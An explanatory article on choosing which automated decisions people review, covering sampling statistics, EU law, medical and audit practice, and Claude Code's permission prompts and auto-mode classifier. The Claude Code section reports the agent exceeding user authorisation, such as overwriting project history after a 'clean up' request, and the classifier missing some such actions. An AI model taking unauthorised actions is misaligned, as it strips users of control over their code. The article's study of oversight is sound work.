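# Choosing which automated decisions people review: random samples, high-stakes cases and disagreements between systems

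## Four ways to choose what a person checks

Automated systems approve payments, sort job applications, flag suspicious scans and remove posts from websites. The organisations that run them often want people to review some of these decisions. In a review, a person examines one automated decision and can confirm or change it. Software usually makes decisions much faster than people can review them, so someone has to choose which ones to review.

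People had to choose what to check before there were computers. *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, a handbook page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of bullets in the Second World War. Testing a bullet uses it up, so an army could not test them all and still have any left, but if it tested none, it might discover the duds in battle. Harold Dodge, who helped to popularise acceptance sampling, proposed testing a random sample from each lot and using the result to accept or reject the whole lot. NIST also lists cost and time as reasons to sample, and these are the reasons that apply to automated decisions, since reviewing a decision does not use it up.

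The share of automated decisions that people check can be very small. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) used a rule-based program and three language models to label 121,070 descriptions of grants to US universities, to find out how much of the money had a stated research purpose. People read 651 of the descriptions, about one in 186.

If an organisation doesn't choose which decisions people review, the order of the queue determines which ones they reach. *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias* (2026) simulates language-model agents that allocate scarce resources and a separate agent that audits them with limited capacity. With the same cases and capacity, coverage was 65.6% when the auditor took cases in order of arrival and 91.7% when it took the riskiest first.

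### The four choices

If people review every decision, nobody has to guess where the errors are, and no error takes effect just because nobody looked at it. Apart from cost, the main objection is that reviewers may miss errors when errors are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%. According to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect, and most attempts to reduce it have had little success. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that targets appear in well below 1% of cases in cancer screening and baggage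 checks. Reading a benefit decision is a different task from searching an image, so the size of the effect may differ. But a reviewer who sees 99 correct decisions for every wrong one works in similar conditions.

A random sample consists of cases drawn by chance with known probabilities. Its main advantage is that reviewers can generalize from it to all the cases, including those nobody checked. It also requires no theory about where errors occur, so it can reveal kinds of error that nobody expected. The drawback is that most of the decisions people review will be correct.

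Targeted review assigns people to the decisions where a score, a rule or the stakes suggest they will do the most good. Stakes are separate from the risk of error, so a decision that is very likely to be right can still deserve review if a mistake would have serious consequences. In Koomullil's data, the word "Education" was the entire description for 45,082 grant records worth $13.9 billion. One wrong label for that description would have ruined his estimate of the total for all research grants, which was $13.49 billion.

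With a good risk score, reviewers can find many more errors than they would in a random sample of the same size. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) tested a score for how strongly bias had affected each automated hiring decision. Reviewing the top-scoring 5% of decisions found 55% of the candidates whom bias had harmed, compared with 6% for a random 5%. The top 1% alone contained half of the harmed candidates, so extending the review from 1% to 5% added only about five percentage points. The remaining 45% were among the decisions that nobody would have reviewed.

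Disagreement review is a kind of targeted review that needs no risk score. Reviewers see the cases where two systems, or a system and a person, reach different answers. If the question has a yes or no answer, one of the two must be wrong, though the original decision may still be right. The method misses cases where both systems make the same mistake. Koomullil's three language models all differed from the human reading on 3.8% of the sampled texts, compared with the 0.2% expected if their mistakes were independent.

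### Finding errors and measuring them

People can review automated decisions to correct the wrong ones or to measure how many are wrong. Confirming that a decision was correct does nothing for the first aim, but it is evidence for the second. Reviewing only the worst cases makes that measurement misleading.

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the two aims can conflict, using records of past random audits by the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority. Because the researchers knew what each audit had found, they could replay different ways of choosing 600 audits a year. Random selection recovered $12.7 million over the whole period, while always picking the returns with the largest predicted under-reporting recovered $43.6 million.

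The random method, however, was better at estimating average under-reporting. Over 20 repetitions its errors largely cancelled out, so its average estimate was within 1.5% of the true figure, while the targeted method's average was 16.4% off. A single random sample could still give a poor estimate, because the random method's results varied more between repetitions (a standard deviation of 14.7%, against 8.8% for the targeted method).

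### A million decisions and 10,000 reviews

Suppose a system makes 1,000,000 yes/no decisions, 1% of them (10,000) are wrong, and reviewers have time to check 10,000 decisions. Suppose also, for the moment, that the reviewers recognise every wrong decision they see.

A random sample of 10,000 will contain about 100 errors. The other 9,900 stay in place, so as a way of correcting mistakes this is poor. As a measurement it is rather good. The standard error, which describes how much an estimate typically varies from one random sample to the next, is

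SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the error rate and n is the number of reviews. Here √(0.01 × 0.99 / 10,000) comes to about 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. About 95% of random samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, so the margin is roughly 0.2 points either way. An organisation that found exactly 100 errors could report that somewhere between 8,000 and 12,000 of its million decisions were wrong.

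Precision depends more on the size of the sample than on the fraction of cases it covers, according to Statistics Canada's archived guideline *Sampling*. If the system made 100 million decisions with the same error rate, 10,000 reviews would still measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points, but they would still find only about 100 of the million errors. Halving the margin of error would take four times as many reviews.

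The formula doesn't help when a sample contains no errors, because the estimated p and the standard error are then both zero. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended that surgeons reporting operations without complications use the rule of three instead. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n. This limit is the rate at which there would be a 5% chance of seeing no events in n cases. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for small p gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 10,000 reviews without an error, the upper limit is therefore about 0.03%, or 300 wrong decisions per million.

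A random sample can miss rare but serious errors. Suppose 20 of the million decisions wrongly stop somebody's only income. Each has a 1% chance of entering the sample, so the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. Reviewers would need to look at about 139,000 decisions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Developers of language models face the same difficulty. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model can behave safely throughout a small trial and later tell someone how to make a dangerous chemical. The researchers estimated how likely each test query was to produce the harmful output, then extrapolated from the ten highest probabilities to much larger numbers of queries. When they used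 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of the misuse tests. This method requires a probability for each query, whereas someone reviewing a benefit claim normally has only a verdict of right or wrong.

### Inclusion probabilities

A random sample can include some cases with a higher probability than others. The inclusion probability of a case is the chance, fixed in advance, that it goes to a reviewer. An organisation can set a high probability for risky cases and a low one for ordinary cases and still estimate the total number of errors, as long as it knows the probabilities it used.

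A random sample can be used to estimate a total for all cases by weighting each sampled case. Statistics Canada's *3.5 Estimation* defines the design weight of a case as 1 divided by its inclusion probability, so a case with a 1 in 50 chance of selection stands for 50 cases. In the guide's example, a random sample includes 25 of a school's 100 final-year students, so each sampled student stands for four. If 10 of the 25 have applied to science programmes, the estimate for the school is 40 students.

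The same arithmetic works when some decisions are more likely to be reviewed than others. Suppose a risk score flags 100 of 1,000 decisions, and reviewers check a random 50 of the flagged decisions and a random 45 of the other 900.

| Group | Decisions | Reviews | Inclusion probability | Errors found | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 1/2 | 10 | 10 ÷ 1/2 = 20 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 45 | 1/20 | 2 | 2 ÷ 1/20 = 40 |
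| Total | 1,000 | 95 | | 12 | 60 |

The weighted estimate is 60 errors, or 6% of all decisions. Dividing the 12 errors by the 95 reviews would give 12.6% instead, because flagged cases are more than half of the reviews but only a tenth of the decisions.

Weighting is unbiased, meaning that its estimates average out to the true total over many repeated samples. An error with an inclusion probability of 1/20 adds 20 to the estimate in one sample out of 20 and nothing in the other 19, so it adds 1 on average. Every other error also adds 1 on average, whatever its inclusion probability. Any single estimate can still differ noticeably from the true total. In the table, finding one more error among the unflagged cases would have raised the estimate from 60 to 80.

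The argument fails for cases with no chance of selection. If reviewers had looked only at flagged decisions, their results would have been the same whether the other 900 contained 40 errors or 400. Weighting can't correct this, because the weight would be 1 divided by zero, which is undefined, and there are no findings to multiply. For this reason, Statistics Canada requires every unit in a probability sample to have a known and positive inclusion probability. An organisation can still use a statistical model to guess at the cases it never samples, but the result then depends on the model being right about cases that nobody checked.

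Very small inclusion probabilities also cause problems. An error with a probability of 1/1,000 adds 1,000 to the estimated total in the rare samples that include it. Koomullil tried a design in which people mainly read the texts that seemed to matter most for the total. As some of the probabilities approached zero, the design's confidence intervals contained the true total less often than they should have. Setting a minimum probability for every text improved the intervals.

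The Canadian guideline recommends always including very large units in the sample when a few of them account for much of the total. Their inclusion probability is 1, so each counts once. An organisation can review all of its highest-stakes decisions, sample the rest, and still get a valid estimate from the combined results.

### The reviewer catch rate

Real reviewers miss some errors, although the figures so far assume that they catch them all. The reviewer catch rate is the share of wrong decisions shown to a reviewer that the reviewer recognises as wrong. At a catch rate of 50%, reviewers report about 50 of the roughly 100 errors in the random sample of 10,000. The apparent error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the estimate for the million decisions falls from 10,000 errors to 5,000.

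The margin of error does not account for the errors reviewers miss. For an apparent rate of 0.5% it is about 0.14 points, so the organisation would report a range of 0.36% to 0.64%, which excludes the true rate of 1%. A larger sample would only narrow the range around the wrong number. If the organisation knows the catch rate, it can correct the estimate by dividing by that rate as well as the sampling rate. Each error found then counts as 1 ÷ (0.01 × 0.5) = 200 errors, so 50 found errors give an estimated total of 10,000.

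Researchers measure catch rates by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers notice. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and caught 44% of the planted errors. The rate rose with the size of the error, from 29% for the smallest to 55% for the largest. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. These rates may be higher than in everyday work, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare, and about a quarter of the experts' ratings in *EduPanel* concerned planted errors.

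Reviewers also object to correct decisions, as the *EduPanel* experts did for 10% of the correct outputs. At the same rates, reviewers given the random sample of 10,000 would catch 44 of the 100 errors and wrongly flag about 990 correct decisions, giving an apparent error rate of more than 10% instead of the true 1%. When errors are this rare, an organisation needs to check the flagged decisions again before it publishes an error rate.

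Reviewing a wider range of cases can help more than correcting every error in a narrow set. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of payments in SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. When people reviewed only the cases an AI system had flagged, 17 jurisdictions reached the study's target if reviewers corrected 60% of the genuine errors in those cases, and 21 did if they corrected all of them. Adding ordinary review, which can find errors in unflagged cases, raised the number to 24 even at the 60% rate.

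## A person approves every decision: European law and coding-agent prompts

One argument for reviewing every automated decision about people doesn't depend on error rates. Suppose an automated system wrongly refuses someone's benefit claim. A random sample of claims might show that 99% of refusals are correct, and the agency might use the results to improve the system. Neither the finding nor the improvement helps this claimant unless the claim happens to be in the sample.

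*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes why lawmakers want a person involved in each case. Judges, social workers and other officials are supposed to take individual circumstances into account, and an algorithm that follows fixed rules can't adapt to a situation nobody foresaw. The people affected often receive no notice of an automated decision and have no real chance to challenge it. Studies have also found that people consider decisions by algorithms less fair and trustworthy than those by other people.

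Reviewing a sample of decisions after they take effect can lead to corrections, but by then the claimant may have missed a rent payment. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. Its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) describes oversight of a system in operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before the output takes effect.

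An alternative that takes less work is to review only the decisions that people contest. Green objects that this leaves it to people a decision has already harmed to seek a review, and that many of them don't know they have this right or can't afford to use it.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since May 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, people can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

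An organisation might try to get around the word "solely" by having an employee click "approve" on everything, and regulators have tried to prevent this. Green quotes guidance from the EU's data protection authorities that oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and from the UK Information Commissioner's Office that Article 22 can still apply after a person has "rubber-stamped" a decision. Under this guidance, reviewers need the authority and competence to overrule the system, and must consider all the relevant information alongside its recommendation.

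Some of the guidance also treats very frequent agreement with the system as a sign that decisions are automated in practice. This is a weak test when the system is usually right. If 1% of decisions are wrong, a perfect reviewer overrules an average of two in every 200. About 13% of batches of 200 contain no errors (0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13), and in those batches the perfect reviewer has the same record as someone who approves everything without reading it. Adding deliberate errors to the batches would show which reviewers catch them.

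Courts have examined how much the person involved contributes to a decision. Several drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after the company deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. A district court accepted in 2021 that Uber's staff had investigated the cases, but an appeal court ruled in 2023 that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 22 can therefore still apply when an employee signs the final refusal.

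The EDPS similarly recommends that organisations presume decisions are automated if operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, although its document does not offer a legal interpretation. One of its examples is a tool that police in Durham, England, used to assess whether suspects would reoffend. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool's assessments.

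In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaching Article 22 and failing to inform drivers properly (European Data Protection Board, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*). The case began when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers (CNIL, the French regulator, *Automated decisions*, 2026). Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and persistently low ratings could lead to permanent deactivation. The Dutch authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said a human should have reviewed these decisions first (Xinhua, *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations*, 2026). Uber is appealing. The company says that people are now involved in the decisions and that drivers can challenge them (Hennis, *Meaningful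 Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp*, 2026).

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies many systems used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and how it is used.

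Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule as disproportionate for police, migration, border control and asylum work.

A second person adds less if both people miss the same errors. If each misses half of the wrong matches, and their misses are independent, a quarter of the wrong matches get past both. But both people see the same two faces and know that the system matched them, so their misses probably overlap. Green cites a study of live facial recognition in London in which police officers judged the system's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Two officers with that much confidence in the system would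 confirm many of the same wrong matches.

These duties don't apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an EU amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards and guidelines before the duties begin, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

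The GDPR may also change. On 21 October, member states agreed on a position on a separate set of amendments to data protection law (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reported the next day that negotiations over the final text were still to come (*EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### Sampling under the two laws

Neither article mentions sampling, so whether a sample would be enough depends on what each rule demands for a single decision.

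| Rule | Applies from | Must a person review each decision? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | May 2018 | Yes, for significant decisions, unless an exception applies |
| AI Act, Article 14, general duty | December 2027 or August 2028 | No, but people must be able to oversee the system effectively |
| AI Act, Article 14, remote biometric identification | December 2027 | Yes, two people for each match, unless the law waives the rule |

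On the wording of Article 22, reviewing a sample of decisions isn't enough. If software suspends 1,000 drivers and employees review a random 50 of the suspensions, the other 950 are still solely automated. When one of the exceptions applies, the organisation may let the software decide, and it can then review a random sample to check the quality of the decisions. It would need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate, because the people who ask for a review aren't typical of everyone the software makes decisions about.

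The general duty in Article 14 is more flexible. An employer could combine a random sample with reviews of unusual cases and a way to stop the system, if this provides effective oversight for the risks involved. However, an employer that uses AI to reject job applicants is also subject to the GDPR, so following Article 14 alone would not make unreviewed rejections lawful.

### Permission prompts in Claude Code

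Both laws rely on reviewers to recognise a bad decision when they see one. Coding agents are a good test of this because some ask for approval many times an hour. Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. In manual mode, it asks permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve after enough prompts.

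Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. Approving it did no harm. The testers rejected the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Anthropic's auto mode, in which an automated classifier decides whether to block an action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

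Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the tester and the classifier both had to approve each command, they would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, only six more than the classifier alone. Testers rejected 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, where their review could have added protection. Both approved the remaining 110, so reviewing only their disagreements would not have uncovered those commands.

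People also did worse later in a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Those who reached 50 prompts may have worked faster or less carefully from the start, in which case fatigue explains only part of the difference.

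Several features of the experiment limit how well its results apply to ordinary use. Anthropic was testing its own product shortly before making it the default, and it promotes auto mode as a way for customers to get more work done. The testers had no projects of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with their own code. However, people who know they are being evaluated might also be more careful than usual. With 1,053 testers, sampling error is only about two percentage points either way, but that figure doesn't account for these limitations.

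The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch. Commands that are harmful only if the user didn't want them are harder to judge. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond what the user had authorised, and it missed 17% of them. Even if those 52 were a random sample, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, one user had asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, which did not give it permission to overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant, but this matters much less when the command comes from the experimenters.

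Data from real sessions are consistent with the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for risky work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't give the overall rate of harm in either mode.

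### What people do when there are too many prompts

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove that they are careless, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval. But their settings show that having to approve every command had led many of them to review very little. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users had created rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

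*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of coding agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had allowed actions without a prompt, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 the prompt hadn't given the user enough information to decide. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the file contains. Reading such a prompt more carefully would not help much unless the user also opened the file.

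The practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. This is a problem for tools that use past approvals to learn which permissions a user wants. If someone approved 40 similar commands out of habit, a tool that treats those clicks as a preference will stop prompting for commands the user hasn't been checking.

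Users could therefore catch more errors if they were asked less often. Suppose that a session has 100 prompts and that a dangerous command is equally likely at any point. If the user catches 17% of dangerous commands in the first 50 prompts and 5% in the rest, the average is 11%. Now suppose that a filter shows the user fewer than 50 prompts and lets everything else run. If those prompts include a share r of the dangerous commands, the user catches 17% × r of the total, which is more than 11% if r is above about 65%. A filter that let a third of the dangerous commands run without review would still be slightly safer than showing every prompt, as long as the number of prompts causes the decline in the share caught.

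*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a more detailed model of a reviewer who tires. In its simulations, referring more actions to the reviewer improved safety only up to a point, and referring every action was not the safest policy. The simulations used real data on agents' actions but no human reviewers.

Auto mode applies this idea by leaving people out of most decisions. Reading files and editing them within the project need no check, because users can undo such edits. The classifier judges the remaining actions in two steps. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, a quick first step wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions, and a slower second step reduced this to 0.4%. However, adding the second step meant that 17% of the 52 real unauthorised actions got through, up from 6.6%. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude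 Code goes back to asking the user.

Anthropic says that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves each action. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, which is a form of targeted review based on stakes.

### Approving a plan instead of each step

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as evidence that people scrutinise plans more closely. That may well be true, but a plan also covers many actions, which gives users more to object to. If users had an independent 3% chance of objecting to each action, they would reject 39% of plans with 16 actions (1 − 0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.39) without paying more attention to each action. They may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach,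 even if nothing in it is dangerous. To compare how often people catch errors in each, researchers would have to plant the same error in a plan and in a single prompt.

Asking for fewer, larger decisions at least takes less of the user's time. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes systems that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision about a plan. Devin, another coding agent, asks the user to approve the plan and later the finished code. The second approval matters because a plan doesn't settle everything the agent will do. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* had seen agents stay within their permissions but do more than they were asked.

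Experienced users seem to choose to approve fewer individual steps. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that these users approve actions automatically more often than other users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They let the agent work until something looks wrong, then step in. This only helps if they notice the problem in time.

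### Physicians and a failing AI system

Approval fatigue may also affect engaged people making important decisions. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested medical judgements in a much shorter session. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers call them physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. All learned at the start that the system had been 96% accurate in validation.

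The experiment deliberately made the system less accurate with each block of ten recordings. The system was right for 90% of the first block, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the last. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Because the system was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, that 58% is also the reviewer catch rate. Somebody guessing at random would have caught 50% of the errors.

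Half of the participants gave their own answer before they saw the system's, which researchers had expected to make people more independent. Answering first didn't improve accuracy overall, and in the last block this group was right 52% of the time, against 65% for those who saw the system's answer first. Their initial answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so in the later blocks some of them were abandoning correct answers after seeing the system's. Participants' confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the system. The researchers suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96% may have led people to doubt themselves instead of the machine.

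In the first block, participants with the AI's help were 81% accurate, while the AI alone would have been 90% accurate. Participants introduced more errors than they removed when the AI was good. When it was poor, they corrected some of its mistakes, but those who had first answered alone would have been more accurate if they had kept their own answers.

Only six of the 48 said without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 said so when asked directly about changes. The decline was extreme, and the researchers could not rule out effects of the fixed order of the blocks. In the last block, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, so the AI's wrong answers may not be the only cause of the drop there. But the experiment lacked a hospital's time pressure and competing tasks, which would probably make a fault harder to notice.

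Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect such a fault, because they can monitor many cases at once. A small random sample would be enough to detect a decline this large. If the system's accuracy had fallen from 96% to 60%, 12 of 20 randomly chosen answers would be right on average. At 96% accuracy, the chance of 12 or fewer correct answers is less than one in a million. The hospital would need a reliable diagnosis for each of the 20 patients, perhaps from an ultrasound scan, but it wouldn't have to rely on anyone noticing the problem during a busy clinic.

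### Ben Green's alternative: institutional oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. Green argues that all three rely on people to judge an algorithm's recommendations, an ability people mostly lack. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones. Training reduces automation bias without removing it, and explanations can make people trust wrong answers more.

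A second objection is that human oversight can make matters worse by reassuring people. An agency can adopt an unreliable system because an official will check its output, then blame the official when something goes wrong. After Detroit police wrongfully arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed poor detective work. Green holds the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than the officer who followed it.

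Green proposes moving the main check to the decision to adopt an algorithm. An agency would have to explain in a written report why the algorithm is suitable for the task. If the plan includes human reviewers, the agency would also have to test whether people can do the job, first in experiments with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use the system. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has had a similar procedure for surveillance technology since 2018, in which the city council decides on each proposal.

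The evidence on reviewers is more mixed than the proposal might suggest. Green cites an evaluation of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also considered it promising to have people decide before they see the algorithm's answer. This had helped in earlier experiments but did not help with the heart sounds. These results support his demand for tests of each system and its reviewers, because success in one setting does not reliably predict success in another.

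An institution's approval of an algorithm doesn't ensure that a person considers each benefit claimant's case. Green addresses this by dividing decisions into three groups. If a decision requires a lot of individual judgement and the algorithm isn't trustworthy, a person should make it without the algorithm. If decisions require little judgement and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can make most of them, and too much human involvement could make them worse. In the remaining cases, a person should decide by default, with help from an algorithm only if tests show that it improves the results. People whose circumstances need attention would then have their case considered from the beginning, which a reviewer who sees an algorithm's recommendation may not do. This requires more staff, however, and agencies often automate decisions because they are short of staff.

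Agencies would have to keep monitoring an algorithm after approval, for example by recording when officials override it and looking for racial disparities. A record of overrides contains only the decisions that officials changed. To estimate how many wrong decisions officials accepted, the agency would also need someone else to decide a random sample of the accepted cases again without seeing the algorithm's answer.

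## Financial audits: all items, chosen items or a sample

Financial auditors check whether a company's accounts are right. A large company records far more transactions than they could examine one by one, so their professional rules cover how to choose which ones to examine. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which many countries adopt. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditing listed companies.

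The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, its standard on audit evidence, and ISA 500 give auditors the same three ways to select what they test. Auditors can test every item, which suits an account with a few large entries. They can select specific items, such as all invoices above a certain amount or those that look suspicious, which is a form of targeted review. They can also test an audit sample to learn about all the items. Auditors often combine these methods within one account. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the US standard on sampling, they should examine every item for which the risk of relying on a sample isn't justified. An example is an entry so large that an error in it alone could exceed the tolerable misstatement, the largest error the auditor can accept in the account. They can sample the rest.

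An audit sample doesn't have to be random. *AS 2315* requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, but it allows "haphazard" selection, in which the auditor picks items without following a pattern or using random numbers. ISA 530, the international standard on sampling, also covers statistical and non-statistical methods in the text adopted by New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB). In a haphazard sample nobody knows each item's chance of being selected, so the auditor can't calculate a margin of error. The PCAOB expects such a sample to be at least about as large as an efficient statistical one. That size helps limit chance variation, but it doesn't correct for bias, such as an auditor's tendency to avoid invoices with thick files.

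### Why auditors can't project from chosen items

Under *AS 1105*, results from specifically selected items "cannot be projected to the entire population". Suppose an auditor checks every invoice above $100,000. These invoices total $6 million, and the auditor finds that the total is $60,000 too high, or 1%. The auditor cannot apply that rate to the other $4 million of invoices and add $40,000 to the estimated error.

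But the company may require a senior manager to approve every large invoice, in which case the smaller ones could contain more errors. If the auditor had picked invoices that looked suspicious, the others could contain fewer. The auditor's findings would be the same however many errors the other invoices contained, because those invoices had no chance of being selected. A sample, by contrast, is meant to be representative. AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2017), a guide from the American accountants' institute, explains this as a belief that the results correspond, at a stated level of risk, to what the auditor would have found by examining everything.

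Auditors project errors found in a sample to the population it came from, but count errors in items examined in full at their actual value. In an example from the PCAOB, an auditor tests every twentieth item in a population of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Dividing by the fraction sampled, 1/20, gives a projected error of $60,000. If the items examined in full contained another $15,000 of errors, the total would be $75,000, which the auditor would compare with the tolerable misstatement.

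An auditor who tests only specific items still has to consider the others, as the PCAOB's *Amendments Related to Aspects of Designing and Performing Audit Procedures* (2024) made explicit. The auditor should determine whether there is a reasonable possibility that the remaining items contain a material error, meaning one large enough to matter to people who rely on the accounts. If there is, the auditor should test for it.

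### Monetary-unit sampling

Auditors can also make large items more likely to enter a random sample. In monetary-unit sampling, each dollar in the account has an equal chance of selection, and the auditor examines the whole invoice that contains a selected dollar. A $50,000 invoice is then 50 times as likely to enter the sample as a $1,000 invoice.

Suppose a company's accounts show that customers owe it $10 million, and the auditor can tolerate an overstatement of $500,000. The sample size is

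n = balance × confidence factor / tolerable error = 10,000,000 × 3 / 500,000 = 60

The confidence factor of 3 comes from the rule of three. If all 60 sampled dollars are correct, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the overstatement is less than $500,000. The PCAOB uses the same arithmetic in an example about checking a company's procedures, where an auditor who finds no failures in 60 items may accept that the failure rate is probably below 5%.

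To select the 60 dollars, the auditor lists the invoices with a running total and divides $10 million by 60, which gives an interval of about $166,667. The auditor picks a random starting point within the first interval, then takes every 166,667th dollar. An invoice of at least $166,667 can't fit between two selected dollars, so the auditor will always examine it. A smaller invoice's chance of being selected is its amount divided by the interval.

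| Invoice amount | Inclusion probability | Each dollar of error counts as |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.6% | $167 |
| $10,000 | 6% | $16.67 |
| $50,000 | 30% | $3.33 |
| $100,000 | 60% | $1.67 |
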